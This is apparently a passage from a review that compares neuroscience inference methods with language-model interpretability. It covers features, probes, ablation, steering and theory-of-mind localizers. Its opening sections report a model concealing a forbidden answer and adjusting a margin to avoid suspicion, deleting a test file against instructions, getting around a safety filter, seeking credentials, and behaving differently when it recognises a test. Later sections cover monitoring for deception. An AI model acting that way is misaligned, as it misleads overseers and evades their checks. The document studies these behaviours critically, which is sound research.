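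The system card describes an episode involving an earlier version of the model. The model was not allowed to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted this answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features related to avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose the margin.

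Anthropic inferred that the model was covering up what it had done. This is convincing mainly because the model had written out its reasoning, and the case would be nearly as strong without the features. The features mattered more when Anthropic judged whether the search was deliberate. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was an accident. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the features would be active during a deliberate search. If they are inactive in half of deliberate searches, then finding them inactive here can at most double the odds that this search was an accident.

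The features do seem to miss things. In another task, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any. Anthropic examined its activations with an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned grading, but the researchers found no features for awareness of a grader. They suspected that their autoencoder was at fault, perhaps because it was too small to learn such a feature.

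An active feature can also fit more than one interpretation. In one session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a risky setting into a program, so the model planned to leave a place for the user to add it. Features related to evasion and secrecy became active, although the text mentioned neither. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was getting around a check, but did not show that it thought doing so was wrong.

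Anthropic was less careful in interpreting a coding task in which a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files. The model emptied the files instead, which solved the task. While it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, and the system card describes the model as representing what it did as morally wrong. The system card reports no behaviour or experiment that supports this, so the inference rests entirely on the label.

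Steering showed that such a label can mislead. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Turning the feature down made the model do the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused and called the task unsafe. High activation of this feature can therefore precede either a violation or a refusal.

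### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would, and may not mention that it has noticed. Anthropic applied the verbalizer to simulated conversations from its audits, after removing scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Its output indicated awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the model's turns, and the model's own text mostly didn't mention this awareness. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company and found signs of such awareness in seven.

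The signs were therefore about 29 times as common in audits as in coding sessions. Few brain researchers have had such a direct measure of selectivity, but audits differ from coding sessions in much more than being tests. In one audit, for example, a user asks a shopping assistant to buy weapons-grade uranium. The verbalizer may be responding to how contrived the situation is, whether or not the model treats it as a test. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs could be more common in real high-stakes conversations. A better control would use real conversations about equally dramatic subjects.

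Anthropic also built a probe by subtracting activations on ordinary prompts from activations on prompts that described the same situations as being tests. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. A steering experiment on an early version of the model gave better evidence. When researchers suppressed directions related to test awareness, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users' harmful requests. Suppressing random directions had weaker effects or no significant effect. This suggests that a representation of being tested affects the model's behaviour, although it can't confirm the verbalizer's description of any particular conversation.

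### Deception features and claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used features to investigate whether a model means what it says about itself. They instructed Llama 3.3 to keep its attention on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious. They chose six features with labels about deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", and in each trial turned between two and four of them up or down together. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 16% with them turned up.

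They argue that if the claims were role-play, turning up the role-play features should have produced more of them. It produced fewer, so they suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny being conscious. They do not claim that any current model is conscious.

They ran several checks on this interpretation. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test for common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. They took this as a sign that the features affect honesty in general. The same steering hardly changed how readily the model wrote violent or sexual material, so it had not simply weakened all the restraints from training. Steering also produced no claims of consciousness after three other prompts, including one about consciousness as a concept.

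The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence than it looks. Both scores come from steered models, so turning the features up could produce the gap by making answers worse, even if turning them down doesn't make the model more honest. A wrong answer may also be a mistake rather than a lie. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate the way people write about their experiences without representing this as role-play. Role-play features would then be no evidence of whether its claims were sincere.

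A month earlier, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had published a more direct test in *The Secret Agenda*. They made each model the secret leader of one team in a game, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and all 38 models lied at least once. In Llama 3.3, the researchers turned a feature with the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", fully down and fully up, but the model kept lying. Adjusting other features with deception-related labels did not stop it either, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

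In one of Google's Gemma models, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features DeLeeuw and colleagues checked, only one, which concerned secrecy, was reliably active. They call their results preliminary and ran few trials per model. But if suppressing a "deception" feature doesn't make a model answer truthfully about its role in a game, there is little reason to assume that it does so for questions about consciousness. Berg and colleagues showed that their features affect the model's answers, but not that the labels describe what changed.

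### When most alarms are false

Even a feature that does track deception can give mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Consider an example with invented numbers. A feature is active in 90% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones, and one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 transcripts, an auditor would expect these counts:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 4,995 |
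| Feature silent | 10 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The probability that an alarm is right is 90 / (90 + 4,995), or about 1.8%, even though the Bayes factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which counts as strong evidence. The alarm raises the probability of deception almost 18-fold, but deception was very unlikely to begin with.

A real detector with far fewer errors would have the same problem. The deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, but if one chat in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

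Adding a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the invented example, if two detectors had the same error rates and independent errors, an alarm from both would have a Bayes factor of 18 × 18 = 324 and would be right about 24% of the time. But a transcript that quotes a story about fraud could easily cause a false alarm in both.

The share of the feature's alarms that are correct also depends on where the transcripts come from. In a test designed to provoke lying, one transcript in ten might be deceptive, and two-thirds of the alarms would then be correct. An auditor who expected the same share in ordinary use, where deception is rarer, would greatly overestimate it.

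### Counting over millions of texts

Poldrack had to estimate selectivity from published studies, but an interpretability researcher can run one model on millions of texts and count how often a feature is active. Ordinary documents are especially useful for testing a claim that the feature reveals the model's own deception. The model isn't deceiving anyone while it is only reading them, so every activation is a false alarm and nobody has to label the texts. The researcher can then read passages from the whole range of activation strengths, not just the strongest, to see what else the feature responds to. She should also count activations in honest transcripts of the model's own work, since an auditor would be monitoring transcripts of that work.

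A researcher needs many transcripts to show that a deception feature rarely gives false alarms. If the feature doesn't activate in any of 3,000 randomly chosen honest transcripts, she can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, because a feature with that rate would not activate in any of them only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about 3 million transcripts. Measuring how much deception the feature misses is harder, because she needs transcripts in which she knows the model was deceptive.

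Published work on safety-relevant features has only partly addressed error rates. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their vectors over large collections of documents and chatbot conversations, but they examined the strongest activations and did not estimate error rates. Anthropic's system card describes a few of the training transcripts that features flagged, but does not report what share of flagged transcripts contained misconduct. Its count of seven coding turns in 2,700 is closer to a false-alarm rate, but it applies to the verbalizer, not to any labelled feature.

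### Readings as leads

Researchers can defend all this by saying that they treat an active feature only as a reason to look more closely, which Calzavarini and Cevolani call weak reverse inference. Anthropic's February 2026 system card describes features and related methods as "practical tools" in its alignment assessment. Even a poor detector can be good enough for weak reverse inference. In the invented example, an auditor who reads only the 5,085 flagged transcripts will find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and skip about 95% of the reading.

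The defence holds if the auditor can recognise misconduct without relying on the feature. In one training episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while Mythos Preview searched for files about how its task would be scored. The transcript included the model's search commands, so anyone could check what it had done. Even then, an auditor who knows the label may see manipulation in a harmless search for files. She can guard against this by mixing in transcripts that no feature flagged and hiding the labels from the people who read the transcripts.

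The defence does not justify assuming that a transcript is honest because the feature is inactive, since nobody would have read the ten deceptive transcripts that the feature missed. It also fails when nothing in the transcript could confirm the interpretation of the feature, as when a model recognises a test but never mentions it. The auditor then has to run an experiment, such as varying how obviously the scenario is a test and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

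## Changing a part to learn what it does

Besides varying the scenario a model is given, a researcher can change a part of the model itself to find out whether the model uses the information she found there. She can't tell this from recordings alone, because activity can reliably accompany a process without taking part in it.

### Readable but unused

Brain researchers have tried to narrow this gap by linking what they decode to what people do. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used brain scans of two groups of 15 people looking at pictures of objects. They trained classifiers on one small patch of brain at a time to make distinctions such as animate versus inanimate. Each classifier draws a boundary between two categories, and some pictures fall close to it. If the brain sorts objects using the same information,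 people should take longer to sort those pictures. Other volunteers, 50 for each distinction, sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could. The researchers then checked whether a picture's distance from the boundary predicted how fast people sorted it.

| Distinction | Voxels where a classifier could read it | Voxels that predicted reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first group | 11,745 | 6,410 |
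| Animate or inanimate, second group | 8,824 | 2,015 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

The counts in the last column come only from animate objects and faces. No voxel predicted how fast people sorted inanimate objects or bodies. The second group's scans covered the whole brain, and classifiers could tell animate from inanimate objects even in prefrontal areas, but the researchers found no link with sorting speed there.

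Even if decoded information isn't linked to behaviour, the brain may use it for another task or combine it over a larger area. Large or colourful objects might be both easier to classify from brain activity and quicker for people to sort, so a link doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. Grootswagers and colleagues say the critical test is to interfere with the brain areas themselves.

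Networks can also encode information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small pre-transformer networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present about 80% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For one network design, it scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word embeddings already trained on other text. In networks that started from random embeddings, the probe scored only 60 to 63%.

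Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted information from BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT could still predict each word in a text. They hadn't masked the words, so its accuracy was 94% before they removed anything. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

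| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

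Probes could accurately detect where phrases started and ended, yet deleting this information did no harm. BERT may use it only in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by about one percentage point. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much harm deletion did.

The random control matters most in the first row, where deleting grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, so that row is weak evidence that BERT needs grammatical relations in particular. The rows for parts of speech are much more convincing.

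### Relevance and role

Deleting information about parts of speech from BERT changed its output, which shows that the information has what Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. They distinguish this from a part's causal role, the operation it performs. For example, disconnecting a car's battery silences the radio, but that doesn't show that the battery tunes in stations.

Adult zebra finches sing a learned song in nearly the same form each time. A brain area called HVC controls the song's timing and receives signals from another area, Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected the Nif of five birds with a drug that silences neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of young birds. Injections slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no effect, so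 the drug leaking into HVC did not explain the change. These results alone would suggest that Nif helps to produce the song.

In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif permanently. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much as before, even though they had not practised in the meantime.

To find out what happened in those two days, the researchers recorded from HVC in four birds after destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped at once, and its pattern during song changed strikingly. The pattern and the song returned over the next few days, although Nif was gone. If HVC got the song's pattern from Nif, the pattern should have stayed abnormal. Nif seems instead to supply excitation that HVC relies on but can adjust to losing. Otchy and colleagues call such an area permissive, and reserve "instructive" for one that contributes information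 or computation the behaviour needs.

They found the same discrepancy in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the timing. They later destroyed that area in one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the rat pressed the lever as well as it ever had.

Later studies show that neither method gives a simple answer. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that the songs of four birds did not change when light was used to disturb the Nif fibres that end in HVC for a fifth of a second at a time. A brief disturbance may therefore miss an effect that a long one reveals. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds in which many of HVC's inhibitory neurons were permanently muted. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days and then recovered a song very like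 the original, although some of HVC's activity stayed abnormal. Recovery is therefore ambiguous too, because the muted neurons had clearly mattered even though the circuit came to work without them.

Ablating a unit in a language model is more like the drug than the permanent lesion, because the weights stay fixed and later layers can't adjust to activations they never received in training. To imitate the lesion more closely, researchers could remove the unit, briefly train the rest of the model on text that doesn't involve the task, and see whether the ability returns.

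### Double dissociation

Damage may harm one task more than another only because the first is harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A harms task 1 but not task 2, and damage to part B harms task 2 but not task 1. If task 1 were simply harder, both injuries should harm it more than task 2.

A double dissociation rules out that explanation but doesn't show what either part does. If disabling one transistor in the microprocessor described earlier stopped only Donkey Kong, and disabling another stopped only Pitfall, the result would be a perfect double dissociation, but neither transistor would have a function specific to its game.

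In a network, the result also depends on how the researcher picks the parts. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited several supposed parallels between brains and language models in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For one test they picked the units most important for Chinese and those most important for English, set each group to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted new sentences. If d(P, L) is the increase in error on language L after removing units P, then

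Chinese selectivity = d(Chinese units, Chinese) − d(Chinese units, English)

English selectivity = d(English units, English) − d(English units, Chinese)

A double dissociation requires both Chinese and English selectivity to be positive. Chinese selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models, but English selectivity was significantly positive in only five. This difference does not necessarily mean that most models keep Chinese in its own units and spread English more widely.

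That conclusion did not hold when the researchers ranked the units differently. They had first ranked units by an estimate of how much changing each one would affect the model's error. When they ranked them by how much more strongly each unit responded to one language than to another, Chinese selectivity and English selectivity were each significant in seven of the nine models they retested. A unit can respond strongly to a language without contributing much to predicting it, so the two rankings pick different units.

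Wu and colleagues also report that the sum of the two selectivities was significantly positive in every model. This is a weaker finding than a double dissociation, because a large Chinese effect can outweigh a negative English one, as it did in Llama 3.1 70B (+8.8 and −4.2). The tests also used only 12 held-out sentences in each language. The safest conclusion is that most of the models have some units that matter more for one language than for the other.

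### Parts that compensate

Ablation can also make an important part look useless. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion methods in animals, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Losing either one causes only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes lasting problems. A researcher who destroyed only one structure in each animal might conclude that eye movements depend on neither.

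Language models can compensate for a disabled layer within a single pass through the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's answer, and how much that score fell when they replaced the output with one from another prompt. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the rise, because the replacement also deprives later layers of input, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than usual and made up part of the loss. Other late layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less.

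Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads, the components that make up an attention layer. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. In experiments, self-repair appeared in several families of models, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

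Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. When a head's output disappears, the total usually shrinks, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains, even if no other component changes. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair as a whole had a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that the components that seem to step in after an ablation already oppose the ablated part in the intact model. These components would act like a lift's counterweight, which pulls against the cabin all the time. If the cabin came off, the counterweight would drop without anyone having switched it on.

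They tested this on four models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two units carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the signal in those units to different strengths λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured the contribution E of other components further on:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

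A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises steadily as λ falls. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three strengths predicted those at strengths in between fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect tested, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda found, though the tasks and measures differed. The evidence for both the law and its limits comes mainly from one true-or-false task.

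Other recent work partly supports this. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers took a small Pythia model and removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. The backup response grew and the opposing heads gradually opposed less, as expected if they offset the retrieval heads' output. But cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the backup response, so the change must reach the backup heads at least partly by other routes.

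Researchers can use compensation to find components they would otherwise miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main circuit first and then tests the remaining components, some of which matter only once that circuit is gone. This is like destroying both eye-movement structures in the brain. A list of important components is therefore incomplete unless it records which other components were working when each one was tested.

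### Selective units and unused paths

Researchers often choose which part to ablate by how selectively it responds, but selectivity is an unreliable guide to importance. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ari Morcos and colleagues, which found that a unit's selectivity can be a poor predictor of how much a network's performance depends on that unit. They also cite later work in which changing units with recognisable meanings did alter the network's behaviour, so each case needs its own test.

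Results in language models are just as uneven. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to find the 1% of units most responsive to each of 67 points of grammar in seven models. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the average drop was 20.9 points in a Gemma model and only 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. The researchers also found no significant relationship between how consistently they identified the same units in both halves of the data and how much accuracy fell when they removed those units.

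An intervention can also work for the wrong reason. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that replacing a network's activity along one direction may change its output through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose two units have activations (x, y). On ordinary inputs, x is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later part of the network reads x. The output equals y, which is always 0. If a researcher searches for the direction whose replacement changes the output most, she will find the one that points equally along both units. Copying the activity along it from an input with the concept, (1, 0), into one without, (−1, 0), gives

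(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, so the direction seems to carry the concept to the output. But copying x or y alone doesn't change the output. The intervention used the difference in x to push y to a value it never normally takes. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which parts to copy separately. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute whether this effect occurs in practice.

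### Steering in 17 models

Steering leaves the same doubt, because it shows that adding a direction can change the output, but the model may never use that direction on its own. Wu and colleagues tested 24 concepts in pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo. The Paris direction passed if adding it made words such as "Eiffel" more likely relative to words about Tokyo, adding the Tokyo direction did the reverse, and adding random directions did neither.

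Researchers usually set the strength in raw units. By that standard, and with a simpler score, steering seemed to work better and better as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But both the activations and the directions differ in length from model to model. The length of the raw direction ranged from 12% to 27% of that of the activation, so the same setting was a gentle push in one model and a hard one in another. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction c of the activation's length:

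h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · d / ‖d‖

Here h is the activation and d the steering direction. This alone did not make the comparison fair, because the researchers still had to find the best layer and strength. At one layer and strength that they picked by hand, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed in the five models, which someone could mistake for a decline with size. When they chose the settings on some concepts and tested them on others, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. Steering had a significant effect at every size, and the effect showed no significant trend with size, although the data could not exclude a moderate rise.

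Steering more strongly does not give clearer evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Paris direction at c = 0.2 turned a story about morning coffee into one set on a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, the model wrote little except "Parisian" and "Paris France" over and over. Even the successful result mainly shows that the direction promotes related words, because the score counted only words.

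The audit's most consistent finding was that a probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from their names in all 17 models, explaining 43% to 68% of the variation. This finding involved no intervention, so it leaves open whether the models use the information, for example to answer questions about distance.

### Comparisons an intervention needs

Most ablation studies now also ablate random parts for comparison, but choosing the same number of parts may not be enough. Units that a localizer picks often have large activations, so setting them to zero changes the network more than zeroing the same number of units with small activations. The random set should therefore change the activations by about the same amount. It is also useful to repeat the test by replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this and still found larger drops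 in performance than for random units.

The researcher should also measure how well the model predicts ordinary text and performs other tasks, including some as difficult as the one she cares about. If everything gets worse, she has damaged the model and learned little about the part. If performance doesn't drop on any of them, she should also remove the part's likely backups before concluding that it does nothing.

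Testing a change at several strengths is more informative than testing it at one. If the behaviour depends on the part, it should change gradually as the strength varies within the activations' normal range. An effect that appears only far outside that range may come from a path the model doesn't normally use, or from general damage.

The most demanding comparison is between explanations. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a part performs and predict which quantities inside the system should change when they disturb it and which should not. Their example is a 2016 study of mice that had to briefly remember a planned movement. Neurons on both sides of the brain were active during the wait. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both sides, the pattern had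 not returned by the end of the wait. Each side could therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. The researchers could tell this only because they had recorded the activity between the disturbance and the movement.

The same approach would help with a feature labelled "deception". If the feature carries a decision to mislead, suppressing it should make the model's answer honest, while a probe in a later layer should find the true answer as easily as before. If the feature helps the model recall facts, suppressing it should also make the probe less accurate. If it only favours certain words, the model should still mislead people, but in different words. The output changes in all three cases, so a researcher who records only whether it changed can't tell which explanation is right.

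## A worked case, the search for a theory-of-mind network in language models

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the localizers that neuroscientists use on people to language models. An announcement from the Swiss university EPFL, *New preprint* (2025), reported that the researchers had analysed 18 models and "found units mirroring the brain's language, theory of mind, and multiple demand networks". The multiple demand network is a group of brain regions that become more active as almost any task gets harder. Two later studies, one of them by some of the same researchers, used much the same method to look for theory of mind, but the three studies seem to disagree.

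### Starting with language

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, and recorded every unit at the output of every layer. For each unit they calculated Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations for sentences and nonwords, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. They defined the model's language network as the 1% of units with the highest t. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 4,096 units, so its network had 1,310 of 131,072 units.

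They then set these units to zero and asked the models to continue "The quick brown fox". With the same number of random units set to zero instead, most models still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog. Without its language units, Mistral 7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". On three sets of language tests, the ten models averaged 73.3% when intact, 70.9% with random units removed and 44.8% with language units removed. Removing only the most language-selective 0.125% of units lowered the average to 61.0%.

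The language units also responded to new material much as human language areas do. They were most active for sentences and much less active for arithmetic, computer code and scrambled nonwords.

This is strong evidence that the units matter, but it doesn't show that they serve only language. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and work out what others believe, which is much of the evidence that those areas are specialised. A text-only model receives every task in words, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do any of them without its language units.

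### Ten stories of each kind

To find theory-of-mind units, they used ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories from the brain localizer described earlier. They averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens in a story and again took the top 1% of units. The published version covers 18 models, but each experiment used ten. Only two models were in both the language and the theory-of-mind experiments. EPFL's announcement doesn't mention this.

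Ten stories are very few for ranking 131,072 units. Even if no unit distinguished beliefs from photographs, about 1% of units would have a t above 2.55 by chance, and a rule that takes the top 1% would still return a full-sized "network". AlKhamissi and colleagues noticed that the theory-of-mind units were more scattered across layers than the language units, and suggested that the small number of stories might be the reason.

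They tested the models on ToMi, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object. In 231 questions a character was absent during the move and so has a false belief about where the object is. In another 389 the character was present. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. These are the scores on the false-belief questions, in percent:

| Model | Intact | Without theory-of-mind units | Without random units |
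|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 |
| Average | 61.7 | 50.9 | 53.8 |

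AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialised units in the first four models in the table. Those models lost 15.5 points on average without their theory-of-mind units and 5.9 without randomly chosen units. The paper gives a very low p-value for this difference, but the models had been sorted by whether they showed the effect, so the test is circular.

Over all ten models, the difference is only 2.9 points, and a paired t-test on the scores in the table gives t = 0.73, far from significant. This result depends heavily on one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, which lost 35 points without random units and only 5 without theory-of-mind units. Leaving it out would raise the difference to 6.6 points and make it significant (t = 3.9), but the only reason to leave it out is that it doesn't fit.

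It is fairer to set aside the last four models, which were at or below chance when intact, because an ablation can't reveal the loss of an ability that a model never showed. Of the six that could do the task, four showed the effect. It grew when the researchers removed 2% of units instead of 1%, with those four models losing 27.4 points on average, against 12.6 for random units. The two Qwen models again showed the opposite pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B still scored 89.6% without its theory-of-mind units but fell to 60.0% when random units were removed.

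It is also unclear what the four models lost. Their scores on the true-belief questions hardly changed. A model would produce this pattern if it had stopped tracking beliefs and simply named the object's current location, but also if it had only become biased toward that answer. Phi's results show that damage of any kind can cause such a shift. Its false-belief score fell by 33 points and its true-belief score rose by more than 10, whichever units it lost.

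The results for reasoning were weaker still. The researchers identified units by contrasting 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones, then tested the models on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. If those units form a multiple demand network, removing them should lower scores more on harder problems. AlKhamissi and colleagues see this pattern in three models, but the published scores clearly support it in only one, Llama 2 13B. Even when intact, that model scored 29% on a test where guessing gives 25%. Phi, another of the three, lost 14.0 points on the easiest problems and 4.6 on the hardest.

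The paper itself calls its results for theory of mind and reasoning "mixed", which is a good deal more cautious than the university's announcement.

### The arithmetic units did more harm

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the search with the same twenty stories. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images, but tested theory of mind only in the 11 language models. Besides ToMi's false-belief questions, they used 686 questions about longer stories and 642 about conversations that characters join and leave. They compared the top 1% of units with the "bottom" 1% and with 15 random draws; AlKhamissi and colleagues had used three draws.

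Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the others, and on the mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm. Jamaa and colleagues then swapped the localizers. On all three sets of false-belief questions, removing units chosen for hard arithmetic lowered scores more than removing units chosen for false beliefs. They conclude that their results are reason to doubt the method.

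The swap is the most damaging result for the idea of a theory-of-mind network. If the arithmetic units matter more for belief questions than the belief units do, the localizers aren't separating the two abilities. The units chosen for hard arithmetic may help with any demanding question, or they may help the model follow instructions, since Jamaa and colleagues made the models answer with the letter of the correct option. A damaged model that wrote something else would presumably have got no credit, even if it still represented the character's belief correctly.

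The comparison with the bottom units is less damaging than it looks. The paper describes them as the least active units, but they are the units with the lowest t-values. A strongly negative t means a unit is more active for the photograph stories, or for the easy sums. Such a unit distinguishes the two conditions as well as one with a strongly positive t, and a network can use low activation as a signal as easily as high activation. So the bottom units are a poor control for the top ones, and it isn't surprising that removing them harmed performance.

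Jamaa and colleagues could also have missed a real effect. If the difference between top and random units varies from model to model as much as in the table above, a paired test on 11 models would detect only an average difference of about eight points or more. But they used more random draws, which should have reduced that variation somewhat.

### Four sets of stories

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had a broader question. They wanted to know whether language models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.68. To look inside 20 of these models, they built four sets of localizer stories:

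- Latent beliefs: stories about false beliefs and desires, against stories about outdated photographs, people's appearance, objects and mechanical causes.
- Communicative intent: deceitful and ironic remarks, against literal and meaningless ones.
- Game beliefs: questions about what a player in a money-sharing game believes, against questions about who ends up with what in the same story.
- Moral intent: someone knowingly harms another person, against someone harming themselves by accident.

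GPT-5 wrote 100 new items for each of the 14 conditions, using examples from published brain studies. Nobody has tested the new items on people in a scanner.

Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the answer instead of averaging over the whole story. They kept only units with a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests, and never more than 1% of the model. The localizer could therefore return a small network or none at all, which the earlier rule made impossible. They ranked units by the absolute value of t, so a unit could qualify even if it was less active for the belief stories.

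They also tried a stricter, "conjunctive" selection. With several target conditions S and several control conditions C, a unit's score is its lowest t over all the pairs:

score = min t(Sⱼ, Cₖ)

Suppose a unit has a t of 6 when the researcher compares false beliefs with photographs, but only 0.5 when she compares them with descriptions of people. The unit probably responds to people, and its conjunctive score of 0.5 or less excludes it. In the brain study that used these stories, the simple contrast failed to rule out the number of people as the explanation for one region's response.

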